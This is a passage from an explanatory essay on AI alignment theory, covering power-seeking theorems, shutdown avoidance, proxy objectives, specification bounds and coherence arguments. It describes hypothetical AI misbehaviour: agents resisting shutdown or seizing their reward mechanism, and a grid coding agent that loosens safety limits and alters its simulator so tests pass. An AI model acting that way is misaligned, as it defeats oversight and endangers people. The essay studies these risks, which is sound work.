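How much harm this does depends on how low the ignored attributes can go. Parks cannot have less than zero land, so no objective in the town example can bring the true value below 3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for a loss without limit. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. This condition tends to hold when each extra amount of an attribute brings less benefit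 or uses up more capacity. When it holds, optimisation will end below any given level of utility if one of the ignored attributes can fall far enough.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a company that recommends online content. The company values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As the system optimises that objective, true utility, which depends on all four attributes, rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective includes.

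The theorems do not apply if the attributes do not compete for anything, if the objective includes everything of value, or if the robot stops well short of the maximum. The model also assumes that cutting one attribute always makes room for more of another, so it leaves out attributes that help to produce one another. For example, a factory owner who cares only about output still has to feed the workers. An AI that needed human labour would likewise have a reason to look after people, but only for as long as it needed them.

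Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the loss. If the robot holds every ignored attribute constant, and its objective values the others as the human does, any gain in its score is a real gain for the human. But the robot would have to protect a large set of things nobody has listed. Alternatively, the human can keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and leaves people able to intervene. If the robot might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain in its score, the human can rule out a loss only by switching it off at once.

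### Why resources and control help with almost any goal

A capable agent might stop people from intervening. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. Researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. The usual examples are survival, resources, information, better reasoning and keeping one's final goal unchanged. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these are forms of power. An AI that makes paperclips and one that proves theorems would build very different worlds, but both could use the same matter and energy, and both would achieve less if people switched them off.

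The amount of control an agent needs depends on how ambitious its target is. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and new inventions 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world yields 10⁶⁰. An AI with a target of 15 has little obvious use for world domination, but an AI that maximises the number of widgets has a strong reason to seek it.

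Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents that move among a finite set of states, each with a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and an *optimal policy* collects as much reward as possible.

A simplified version of their example has a starting state with two exits. One leads to "off", where the agent stays forever. The other leads to a corridor, from which the agent can enter room A or room B and stay there. Only the long-run average reward matters, so the reward in the corridor makes no difference. Three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the three final states in six ways.

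| Reward for "off" | Reward for room A | Reward for room B | Best final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room B |

The optimal policy avoids shutdown in four of the six cases. This holds for any three different rewards, because only their order matters. The proof takes each case in which "off" has the highest reward and swaps that reward with room A's, which makes room A best. Each case that favours shutdown therefore has a matching case that favours staying on, and there are further cases in which room B is best. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred.

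The general theorem extends this to larger sets of long-run outcomes. Suppose relabelling some states turns a smaller set into part of a larger one. If neither set overlaps with the agent's remaining options, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour survival, although most of them look nothing like the game's real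 scoring.

Keeping options open need not be destructive. Turner and colleagues suggest that most reward functions would lead an agent not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the agent with fewer options. The robot that crushes a vase to gain 0.4 heads is an exception, because under its objective a world with the vase is worth the same as one without it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

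### From random rewards to trained systems

The theorem counts the reward functions that favour power, but it does not show which ones designers or training will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to choose good rewards and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also wrote that their results do not prove a superintelligent AI would seek power.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the counting itself. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values would turn this person into a robber, but that doesn't mean they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements of the values that favour crime, without making a crime any more likely. Similarly, an agent trained to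 accept shutdown may have had little chance of learning to resist it.

Thorstad also shows that the answer depends on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose designers replace "off" with Dreamland, a large, inescapable network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would behave this way, designers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If they would instead treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

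This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It is weaker against the paperclip maximiser example, because more matter means more paperclips however anyone divides up the states.

Thorstad also distinguishes between finding power useful and pursuing it at any cost. Most people could use more money, but few rob banks, because they also care about fairness and other people. The argument for catastrophe holds only if the agent has no such competing values, or if those values are too weak to restrain it.

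Later work relaxed the assumption that agents are optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) requires only that changing some setting can redirect the agent from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one, which resembles the retargetability in Flint's account of optimisation. Even a crude rule qualifies, such as a six-setting dial that selects outcome A on setting 1 and outcome B on the others. A rule that always selects A doesn't qualify, because no setting changes its choice. But this result also counts settings without showing which are likely, so Thorstad's objection still applies.

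In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár looked at training more directly by considering the set of goals compatible with what an agent did in training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI agents treat human overrides, they argued that an agent that learned one of these goals would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The same paper notes that Turner has since cautioned against drawing conclusions about trained policies from optimal ones, because trained policies do not optimise reward.

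Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose an option that offers everything another option does and something extra. Real choices are rarely so simple, and two kinds of power can be impossible to rank. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options:

- **Rule one out:** the agent eliminates one outcome, and the other three become equally likely.
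- **Boost one:** the agent raises one outcome's probability to 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of 1/6.

An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the fourth, but only 5/6 by making one of the others more likely. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 gets 1/2 by making that outcome more likely, but only 1/3 by ruling out one of the others. We can't tell which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

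The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, because nearly every maximiser would benefit from being able to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney concludes that we may learn little from instrumental convergence about AIs that have strong rivals, but more about an AI with a good chance of near-total control, such as the first superintelligence Bostrom imagined.

### Objectives that count problems

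The AI that ends cancer by vaporising all humans has an objective that counts problems. A little arithmetic shows why ordinary medicine cannot match its score. Suppose an AI's score is minus the number of sick people. If there are N people and each has a probability p of being ill, then

expected score = −p × N

Better medicine lowers p, but p stays above zero as long as people live ordinary lives. With a million people and only one in ten thousand ill, the score is −100. An empty world scores 0, the highest score possible.

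A frozen world can satisfy the objective equally well. The AI could cure everyone who is ill, then put the whole population into a suspended state in which no disease can begin. The number of sick people would stay at zero, and the objective gives no weight to anything else the population might have done.

Objectives that hold a quantity steady also reward freezing the world. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that should keep some quantity v at 15 and receives a score of −(v − 15)². Its expected score is

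−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

where E[v] is the average of v and Var(v) is its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuates. Ordinary good management can bring the average to 15, which removes the second term. Random events still make v fluctuate, so the agent can keep improving its score by taking control of whatever causes them, including people.

If the AI minimises the proportion of people who are ill, instead of the number, it no longer gains from an empty world, where the proportion is undefined. But it could then do well by keeping only the few people least likely to fall ill.

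A better fix is to count only existing people. The designers list everyone alive when the AI starts, and the AI gets a point for each person on the list who is alive and well. The AI now loses a point if it kills any of them, so an empty world, which used to get the best score, now gets the worst. The list has to stay fixed, or the AI could improve its record by removing patients from it. Death also has to count as a failure, or the AI could reduce the number of sick people by killing patients.

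This objective also has loopholes. People born later are not on the list, so the AI has no reason to care for them, and it might prevent births to save medical resources. It could keep the people on the list in sealed rooms to protect them from infections and accidents. If a person in suspended animation counts as alive and well, the frozen world still gets the maximum score. And because every death subtracts a point, the AI has a reason to keep people alive long after they would rather die. Designers could add births, freedom and consent to the objective, but whether they could ever finish adding such terms depends on how much information a safe objective needs.

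## How much would a designer have to specify to make maximising safe?

Designers could respond to these stories by writing a longer objective. If an AI that maximises happiness plans to drug people, they can forbid drugs, then close any other loophole it finds. This works only if they close every dangerous loophole before the AI becomes too capable to correct. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on the information a safe objective would need. Under the paper's assumptions the amount can be enormous, though several of those assumptions are open to challenge.

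### Closing one loophole at a time

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, Yudkowsky argued that patches to an AI's goal would keep failing. In his story, an AI with the goal of human happiness begins by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points whenever it administers heroin. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't banned, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign. The programmers penalise each plan, and the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will.

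Suppose an AI scores heroin at 100, cocaine at 98, a new drug at 97 and jokes at 10. A penalty of 100 reduces heroin's score to zero, so the AI chooses cocaine. It will choose jokes only after the programmers have found and penalised every plan that scores more than 10. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post, points out that close substitutes are likely to exist, because a maximiser probably favoured the banned behaviour for its high score. Something very similar will often score almost as well.

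The argument applies only where the AI searches for plans by their results, there are too many possible plans for anyone to check, and the designers have no exact definition of what they want. In noughts and crosses, designers could forbid the centre square and then confirm that no other square plays the same role. Nobody can check every line of play in chess, but chess programs don't need endless patches either, because the rules define a win exactly. Businesses behave in a roughly similar way when a government outlaws a profitable practice, often moving to the nearest practice that is still legal.

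One commenter objected that reasonable people would not build an AI to maximise something minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because the design looks doomed from the start. That is a fair objection to hand-written lists, but designers have alternatives. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed objective and learns a correction from human preferences. On test problems with known loopholes, this did substantially better than standard preference learning applied to the same objective. But people can give only limited feedback, so designers still need to know how much is enough.

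### A threshold for catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues count bits instead of patches, so their argument covers objectives that designers write in code, learn from human ratings or derive from a list of principles. The argument concerns *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. An AI that learns to imitate people has a different kind of objective, because its training scores the actions themselves.

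In the model, a true reward function r* gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer cannot write r* down in full, so the agent works from a proxy reward function r̂. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is how many bits of information r̂ gives about r*. If the agent builds r̂ from a fixed-length message sent by the designer, the message must contain at least that many bits.

The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer has to choose the proxy before knowing which outcomes will be possible, and this is why most of the specification is needed.

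To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two reference values:

- **Contemporary value, V₀:** the best expected true reward from a policy that contains no information about the environment or about what people want. A humanoid robot running an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- **Primordial value, V̄:** the best expected true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function would do all it could to reach outcomes that might look nothing like the present world.

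A catastrophe is a result below a safety threshold V†, which must be at least V̄ + σ̄/2 and at most V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the unrelated function. An agent that deliberately minimised the true reward could do far worse than V̄, but the model concerns harm that arises as a by-product.

The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. An agent that acted at random would hardly change this value, since even getting a code change accepted takes considerable skill. Suppose a highly capable agent has an objective that rewards fewer outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which improves its score by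 reducing outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. It then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes its tests.

The utility company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch any particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### The lower bound

Theorem 1 states that if maximising r̂ achieves at least the threshold V†, then

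I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here D(a‖b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. This factor grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline V̄ + σ̄/2 of 0.001, it is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) = 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits.

An outcome's *attainability* is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments the agent might face. The number p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If p is small, any single good outcome the designer describes will probably be out of reach. The objective therefore has to work as a contingency plan, with another safe outcome to fall back on each time one proves impossible. Such a plan needs roughly 1/p entries.

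A toy case from the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Every outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and each is attainable with probability 1/4. This is equivalent to dealing all the outcomes at random into four piles and then choosing one pile to be attainable. The agent knows which pile it is and takes the outcome there with the highest proxy score. The designer doesn't know, so the top-scoring outcome in each of the four piles has to be likely to be safe.

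The designer needs about log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits to guarantee a safe outcome in one pile, and at least 4 bits for an even chance of one. Information about one pile doesn't help with another, so an even chance in each of the four piles takes at least 16 bits. Guaranteeing safe outcomes in two piles and neglecting the other two takes 20 bits for the same average result. If each outcome is attainable with probability one in a billion, there are a billion piles and the bound is about 4 billion bits.

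The toy case assumes that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a policy that maximises a random goal. It treats each policy as safe with some probability higher than one in a thousand, say 0.9. An agent that chose a policy at random would then be safe 90% of the time, and one that maximised a random reward function only 0.1% of the time. If the real world has such a gap, the theorem gives how much a designer would have to specify to make an objective safe, but it does not show that the gap exists.

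The table shows how the bound changes with a threshold of 0.5.

| Most attainable outcome | Baseline of 0.001 | Baseline of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits | 9,000 bits |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits | 9 million bits |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits | 9 billion bits |

The bound depends much more on attainability than on the baseline. Making the baseline a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the bound, but making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain multiplies it by a thousand. Four billion bits is 500 megabytes, about as much plain text as 800 novels. That figure is a minimum, so an objective could contain that much information about human preferences and still be unsafe.

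For the power grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest a designer would have to specify far more. Each outcome is the complete record of future requests, data and logs, and they estimate that specifying one might take terabytes. Since any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, the contingency plan might need millions or billions of records.

This estimate is less certain than the theorem. Identifying some safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing one in full. If one record in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick one out, however long the records are. Terabytes are needed only if safe records are extremely rare. They may be, since most possible records are meaningless strings of data, but nobody has measured how rare they are or how attainable outcomes are in a real grid.

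### Why a weaker optimiser can do better

The bound applies to an agent that maximises the proxy without restraint. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns an agent that optimises less hard. Let P₀ be an even spread over all the policies that look equally good before anyone knows anything about the environment or the designer's preferences. The agent chooses a new distribution P over policies to maximise

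λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − D(P‖P₀)

λ measures optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random from P₀, and as λ grows it concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy scores. The theorem is that some proxy and some positive λ will give a result better than V₀, however few bits the designer can send. The only condition is that some policies in P₀ might really be better than others.

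The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. The noise is as likely to raise the score of a bad policy as a good one, so slightly favouring policies with high proxy scores also slightly favours better policies on average.

A small example shows how the gain can disappear. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ordinary policies, half with a true value of 0.4 and half with 0.6, and the proxy scores all of them correctly. It also has one loophole policy with a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.

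| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of choosing the loophole | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 2.6% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 |
| 15 | 43% | 0.33 |
| 20 | 85% | 0.09 |

Moderate optimisation pressure helps because it moves the agent from worse ordinary policies to better ones faster than it moves the agent towards the loophole, which a maximiser would always choose.

Theorem 3 guarantees that a useful level of pressure exists for some proxy, but not that the gain is large or that designers can find the right level. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that designers cannot find it in advance. They use mathematical results about a proxy's error, which is the difference between its score and the true value. Further optimisation continues to help if extremely large errors are rare compared with extremely good outcomes. If large errors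 are more common, the highest scores come mostly from error, and further optimisation can lower the true value. Researchers have proved this only for particular families of probability distributions. Designers cannot tell which case applies without knowing how the errors are distributed, which would require the exact statement of human goals that they lack. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to set a firm limit on optimisation, for example by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

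### When one outcome tells you about another

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad would then not help predict whether a blackout an hour later is also bad. Real preferences have far more structure, and both people and machines rely on it when learning them.

Marklund and colleagues respond with Theorem 2, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent between clusters, so the agent can now generalise perfectly within a cluster but not at all beyond it. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the attainability of the easiest cluster to reach.

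Whether clustering lowers the bound depends on whether the outcomes in a cluster become attainable together or independently. Take a cluster of a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a thousand. Marklund and colleagues consider an environment without randomness and assume that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. The whole cluster is then attainable with probability one in a thousand, the same as a single outcome, so clustering doesn't lower the bound. But if each outcome were attainable independently of the others, the agent could almost certainly reach at least one. The attainability factor would fall from 1,000 to about 1, and the bound from 4,000 bits to 4.

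The second possibility is plausible for some ordinary goals. "The lights stay on and nobody touches the safety limits" covers a vast number of records, and a competent operator can usually bring about one of them. If people value all those records about equally, the bound might be small. A small bound would show only that this theorem does not rule out a safe objective that is easy to write. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, so their claim that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem depends on the assumption that similar outcomes are attainable together.

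The theorem also assumes that the range of attainable outcomes gives no information about the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, describes a reason to doubt this. People have long changed the world to suit themselves, so its present state is evidence of what they want. An agent that found parks in a town could infer that the residents value parks, even if its objective did not include them.

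In the later paper, Marklund and colleagues also replace the primordial value, which they now call problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve. They use *orthogonal value* instead, which is the value of a history of the world that has no connection with human preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution. They illustrate it with the block-building game Minecraft. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with nothing but air, but a program that produced a particular city would have to describe it. They then take the difference between the value of the world without the agent and the orthogonal value, and measure a catastrophe by how much of that difference the agent destroys. A threshold of half the difference would count a ruined city as a catastrophe but not a broken vase.

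### What a pretrained model already knows

Designers today rarely start from nothing, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about what people value and fear. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in a neural network). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits, based on this and earlier work. At 3.6 bits, a model with 1.1 billion parameters could hold about 4 billion bits, and one with a trillion parameters could hold about 900 times as much.

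So 4 billion bits is not prohibitive in itself. But most of what a model stores is unrelated to preferences, and if the most attainable outcome had a probability of one in a trillion, the bound would rise to 4 trillion bits, more than the larger model can hold. As with the robot and the vase, a model's information about people's wishes protects people only if the objective uses it.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) suggests how far prior knowledge can reduce what designers have to specify. Language models planned routes through five small grid worlds, each with a visible score and a hidden safety score. In one, pushing a box into a corner gave a visible score of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a safe detour scored 43 on both. The models never saw the hidden score. They received only a one-bit warning after each dangerous step and used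 the warnings to write rules for their next attempts.

Each run had nine attempts. By the last three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically triggered no warnings in any of the five worlds, and Gemini 3 Flash triggered none in four of them. The final results were the same when the model received only one bit per attempt, which is at most nine bits per run. Without the warnings, reflecting on past attempts could make the results worse. In a boat race, Claude went the right way round by default, but after reflecting on the visible score alone it usually went the wrong way.

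Nine bits were enough because the models could already guess sensibly what might be dangerous. However, the worlds were tiny, and the warnings came immediately from a program that could see the hidden score, which no real supervisor can. Gallego also tested false alarms. When half of all harmless steps triggered one, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, and by 59% in a world that tested whether the model behaved the same without a supervisor.

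### Asking after the fact

Gallego's models also received feedback after they had begun to act, whereas the designer in Theorem 1 has to finish the objective beforehand. In the toy case, if the agent first found out which of the billion piles was attainable and then asked only about that pile, the designer would need to supply about 4 bits instead of 4 billion.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that agents should keep learning preferences during deployment. Designers could comment on the agent's behaviour, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and infer preferences from the world around it. Marklund and colleagues have not proved that this would avert catastrophe, and they name it as a priority for research.

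The agent would also need more than a good objective. It would have to raise new plans with people before carrying them out, describe them honestly and let people change its goal. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky's story of the happiness maximiser might end well if the AI did all this indefinitely, but the entry advises against relying on that. It recommends starting with a list of approved strategies and adding to it cautiously, instead of allowing everything nobody has yet thought to forbid.

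It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to the systems companies deploy now. Developers often stop training early and release the system with its parameters fixed. Such a system does not explicitly maximise any objective while people use it, though some researchers worry that it could behave as if it did.

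## Would a highly capable AI be a maximiser at all?

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is a maximiser because he defined it that way. Researchers disagree about whether a real, highly capable AI would be one, partly because they use the word differently. Some mean only that an observer could describe the AI's behaviour as maximising some score. Others mean that the AI searches through possible plans and picks the one with the highest score. The stories about theorems and paperclips assume that the AI searches in this way and also that its score depends on the whole future of the world.

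| System | An observer can describe it as maximising a score | It searches plans for the highest score | The score covers the world's whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that only twitches | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paperclip maximiser | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only a system with all three properties has a reason to turn a planet into paperclips. A chess program searches extensively for a winning line, but it scores only positions on a board, so planning to take over a power station would not raise its score.

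### What a money pump proves

One argument for expecting maximisers starts from the fact that inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. Suppose a booking program holds a ticket to Paris. It prefers Rome to Paris, Oslo to Rome and Paris to Oslo, and will pay €1 to swap its ticket for one it prefers. A trader swaps the program's Paris ticket for Rome, then Rome for Oslo, then Oslo for Paris, charging €1 each time. The program now has the ticket it started with and €3 less, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

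*Coherence arguments* use examples of this type to support a general conclusion about advanced AI. They usually rely on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It shows that an agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
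- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

The booking program violates transitivity. An AI much cleverer than people would presumably notice and repair any such weakness that people could find, so it should look to people like an expected-utility maximiser.

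Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that this conclusion has almost no content. Take any agent at all, and write h for everything that has happened to it so far and a for its next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The agent gets the maximum score under U at every step by following its pattern of behaviour, and any other behaviour scores lower, so the agent maximises U perfectly. If the agent's life can end, U must award no more points after the first departure from the pattern. Otherwise, the agent might score more by breaking the pattern once to survive. By this standard, even a harmless robot that only twitches counts as a maximiser.

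The same reasoning makes the booking program's behaviour consistent. If it values having gone round the loop, paying €3 to do so fits its preferences. Money pumps show an inconsistency only if we assume that the agent cares about which ticket and how much money it ends up with, and the theorem doesn't require an AI to have such preferences. Building on Shah's objection, Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that a notion of goal-directedness that fits any behaviour cannot imply danger, because not all behaviour endangers humanity.

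Grace nevertheless thinks the coherence arguments show a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. If an AI cares about outcomes in some of its choices, habits that waste resources elsewhere leave it worse off by its own standards, so it has a reason to change them. Training may exert a similar pressure. If developers grade an AI on results, training will tend to remove habits such as making a series of trades that uses up resources and leaves the AI where it started, because they score poorly.

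This is a good reply, but it depends on a premise about how people train AIs, and the theorem doesn't prove that premise. Shah accepts that people will probably build goal-directed systems, but denies that mathematics alone shows they will.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more basic objection in 2023. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse in some way and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about such strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Dutch book arguments show how to extract a sure loss from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, but they constrain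 beliefs, not preferences.

Money-pump arguments might still show that a highly capable AI would be a maximiser, but Thornley argues that they fail to establish completeness. In his example, a person has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. The extra dollar may well not change their attitude, in which case they have a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out.

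A trader could try to exploit the gap. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the person ends up a dollar worse off. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. The person turned down the egg and the dollar in the first swap, so they refuse to trade the album for the egg alone.

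Thornley proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and reason backwards from them. An agent that follows the policy has to remember what it has turned down, but it is safe from every money pump that targets gaps in its preferences. Because its preferences are incomplete, we cannot use the theorem to represent it as maximising expected utility.

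Some defenders replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. They use the term for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid a corresponding kind of self-inflicted loss. That may settle what to call the theorems, but it does not answer his main point that a clever agent could avoid sure losses without ranking everything on one scale.

### Why training might produce a planner anyway

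Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares offer a case that does not rely on a theorem. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines "wanting" by behaviour. An AI wants an outcome, in this sense, if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

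*The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, explains why such behaviour might emerge. A thermostat keeps a house within a range of temperatures, but if its thermometer sticks at a low reading, it will run the heater forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied a digger wasp that would drag a cricket to her burrow and go inside to check the burrow before bringing the cricket in. Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away forty times, and each time she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. In another colony of the same species, a wasp changed her routine after two or three repetitions.

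Yudkowsky and Soares argue that each step away from fixed routines is useful. A driver who learns the street map instead of memorising a list of turns can plan new routes. A general ability to predict consequences and search for plans works against more obstacles than any list of rules. They expect training to produce this ability for the same reason that natural selection did.

Commercial demand also favours AIs that persist and take initiative. According to *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, AI companies have retrained models that seemed lazy, and harder tasks, such as developing medical cures, will require more initiative. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that developers could set practice problems that penalise an AI for doing more than a task needs, but they doubt that companies would do so, because persistence makes an agent profitable.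 *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the leading companies are concentrating on general-purpose agents that plan and act by themselves.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises the book for replacing evidence with parables and analogies. The criticism is partly fair. The examples of the wasp and the driver make it plausible that useful AIs will search for plans, but they provide little evidence about what goals those plans will serve.

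Turner argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that training an AI on a reward need not produce an AI that seeks the reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that a training program uses to adjust a network's parameters, strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action. The network may never represent that number. Suppose the coin robot is rewarded for every portrait its camera counts on the tray. It might simply learn to turn over any coin showing tails. A robot that aimed for a high camera count might glue on printed portraits, but this one would have no reason to.

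However, Bengio and colleagues cite a result showing that if an agent can seize control of its own reward mechanism, its best strategy for maximising reward is to do so and then protect itself. Turner can answer that this result describes an ideal reward maximiser, and that training does not have to produce one.

The gap between reward and goal is only partly reassuring. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a post that shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view, accepts that an AI trained towards one target may end up wanting something else. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they came to want things like good food, warmth and the admiration of friends, and they later invented birth control. If AIs develop in a similar way, Turner's argument makes an AI obsessed with its reward less likely but leaves open the possibility of a planner with some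 other goal that nobody chose.

### Would a single goal make an AI less capable?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026), a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues against the idea of a brilliant, single-minded planner. He starts with the number of possibilities any agent faces. With about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns in a game, chess has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ lines of play, and real situations have unlimited possibilities. Animals cope because their values direct their attention to the few things that matter. For example, fear overrides hunger when an animal hears a twig crack.

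Heylighen argues that language models have learned similar filters from human writing. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will not suggest using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's premise that intelligence does not determine goals, does not apply to these models.

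Developers could force a model to judge everything by the number of paperclips, but Heylighen thinks this would make it less creative and adaptable, even at making paperclips, because it would lose the filters that limit what it considers. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to production would have to list them all, from termites to sunspots, then work out how the remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but could cause rust problems.

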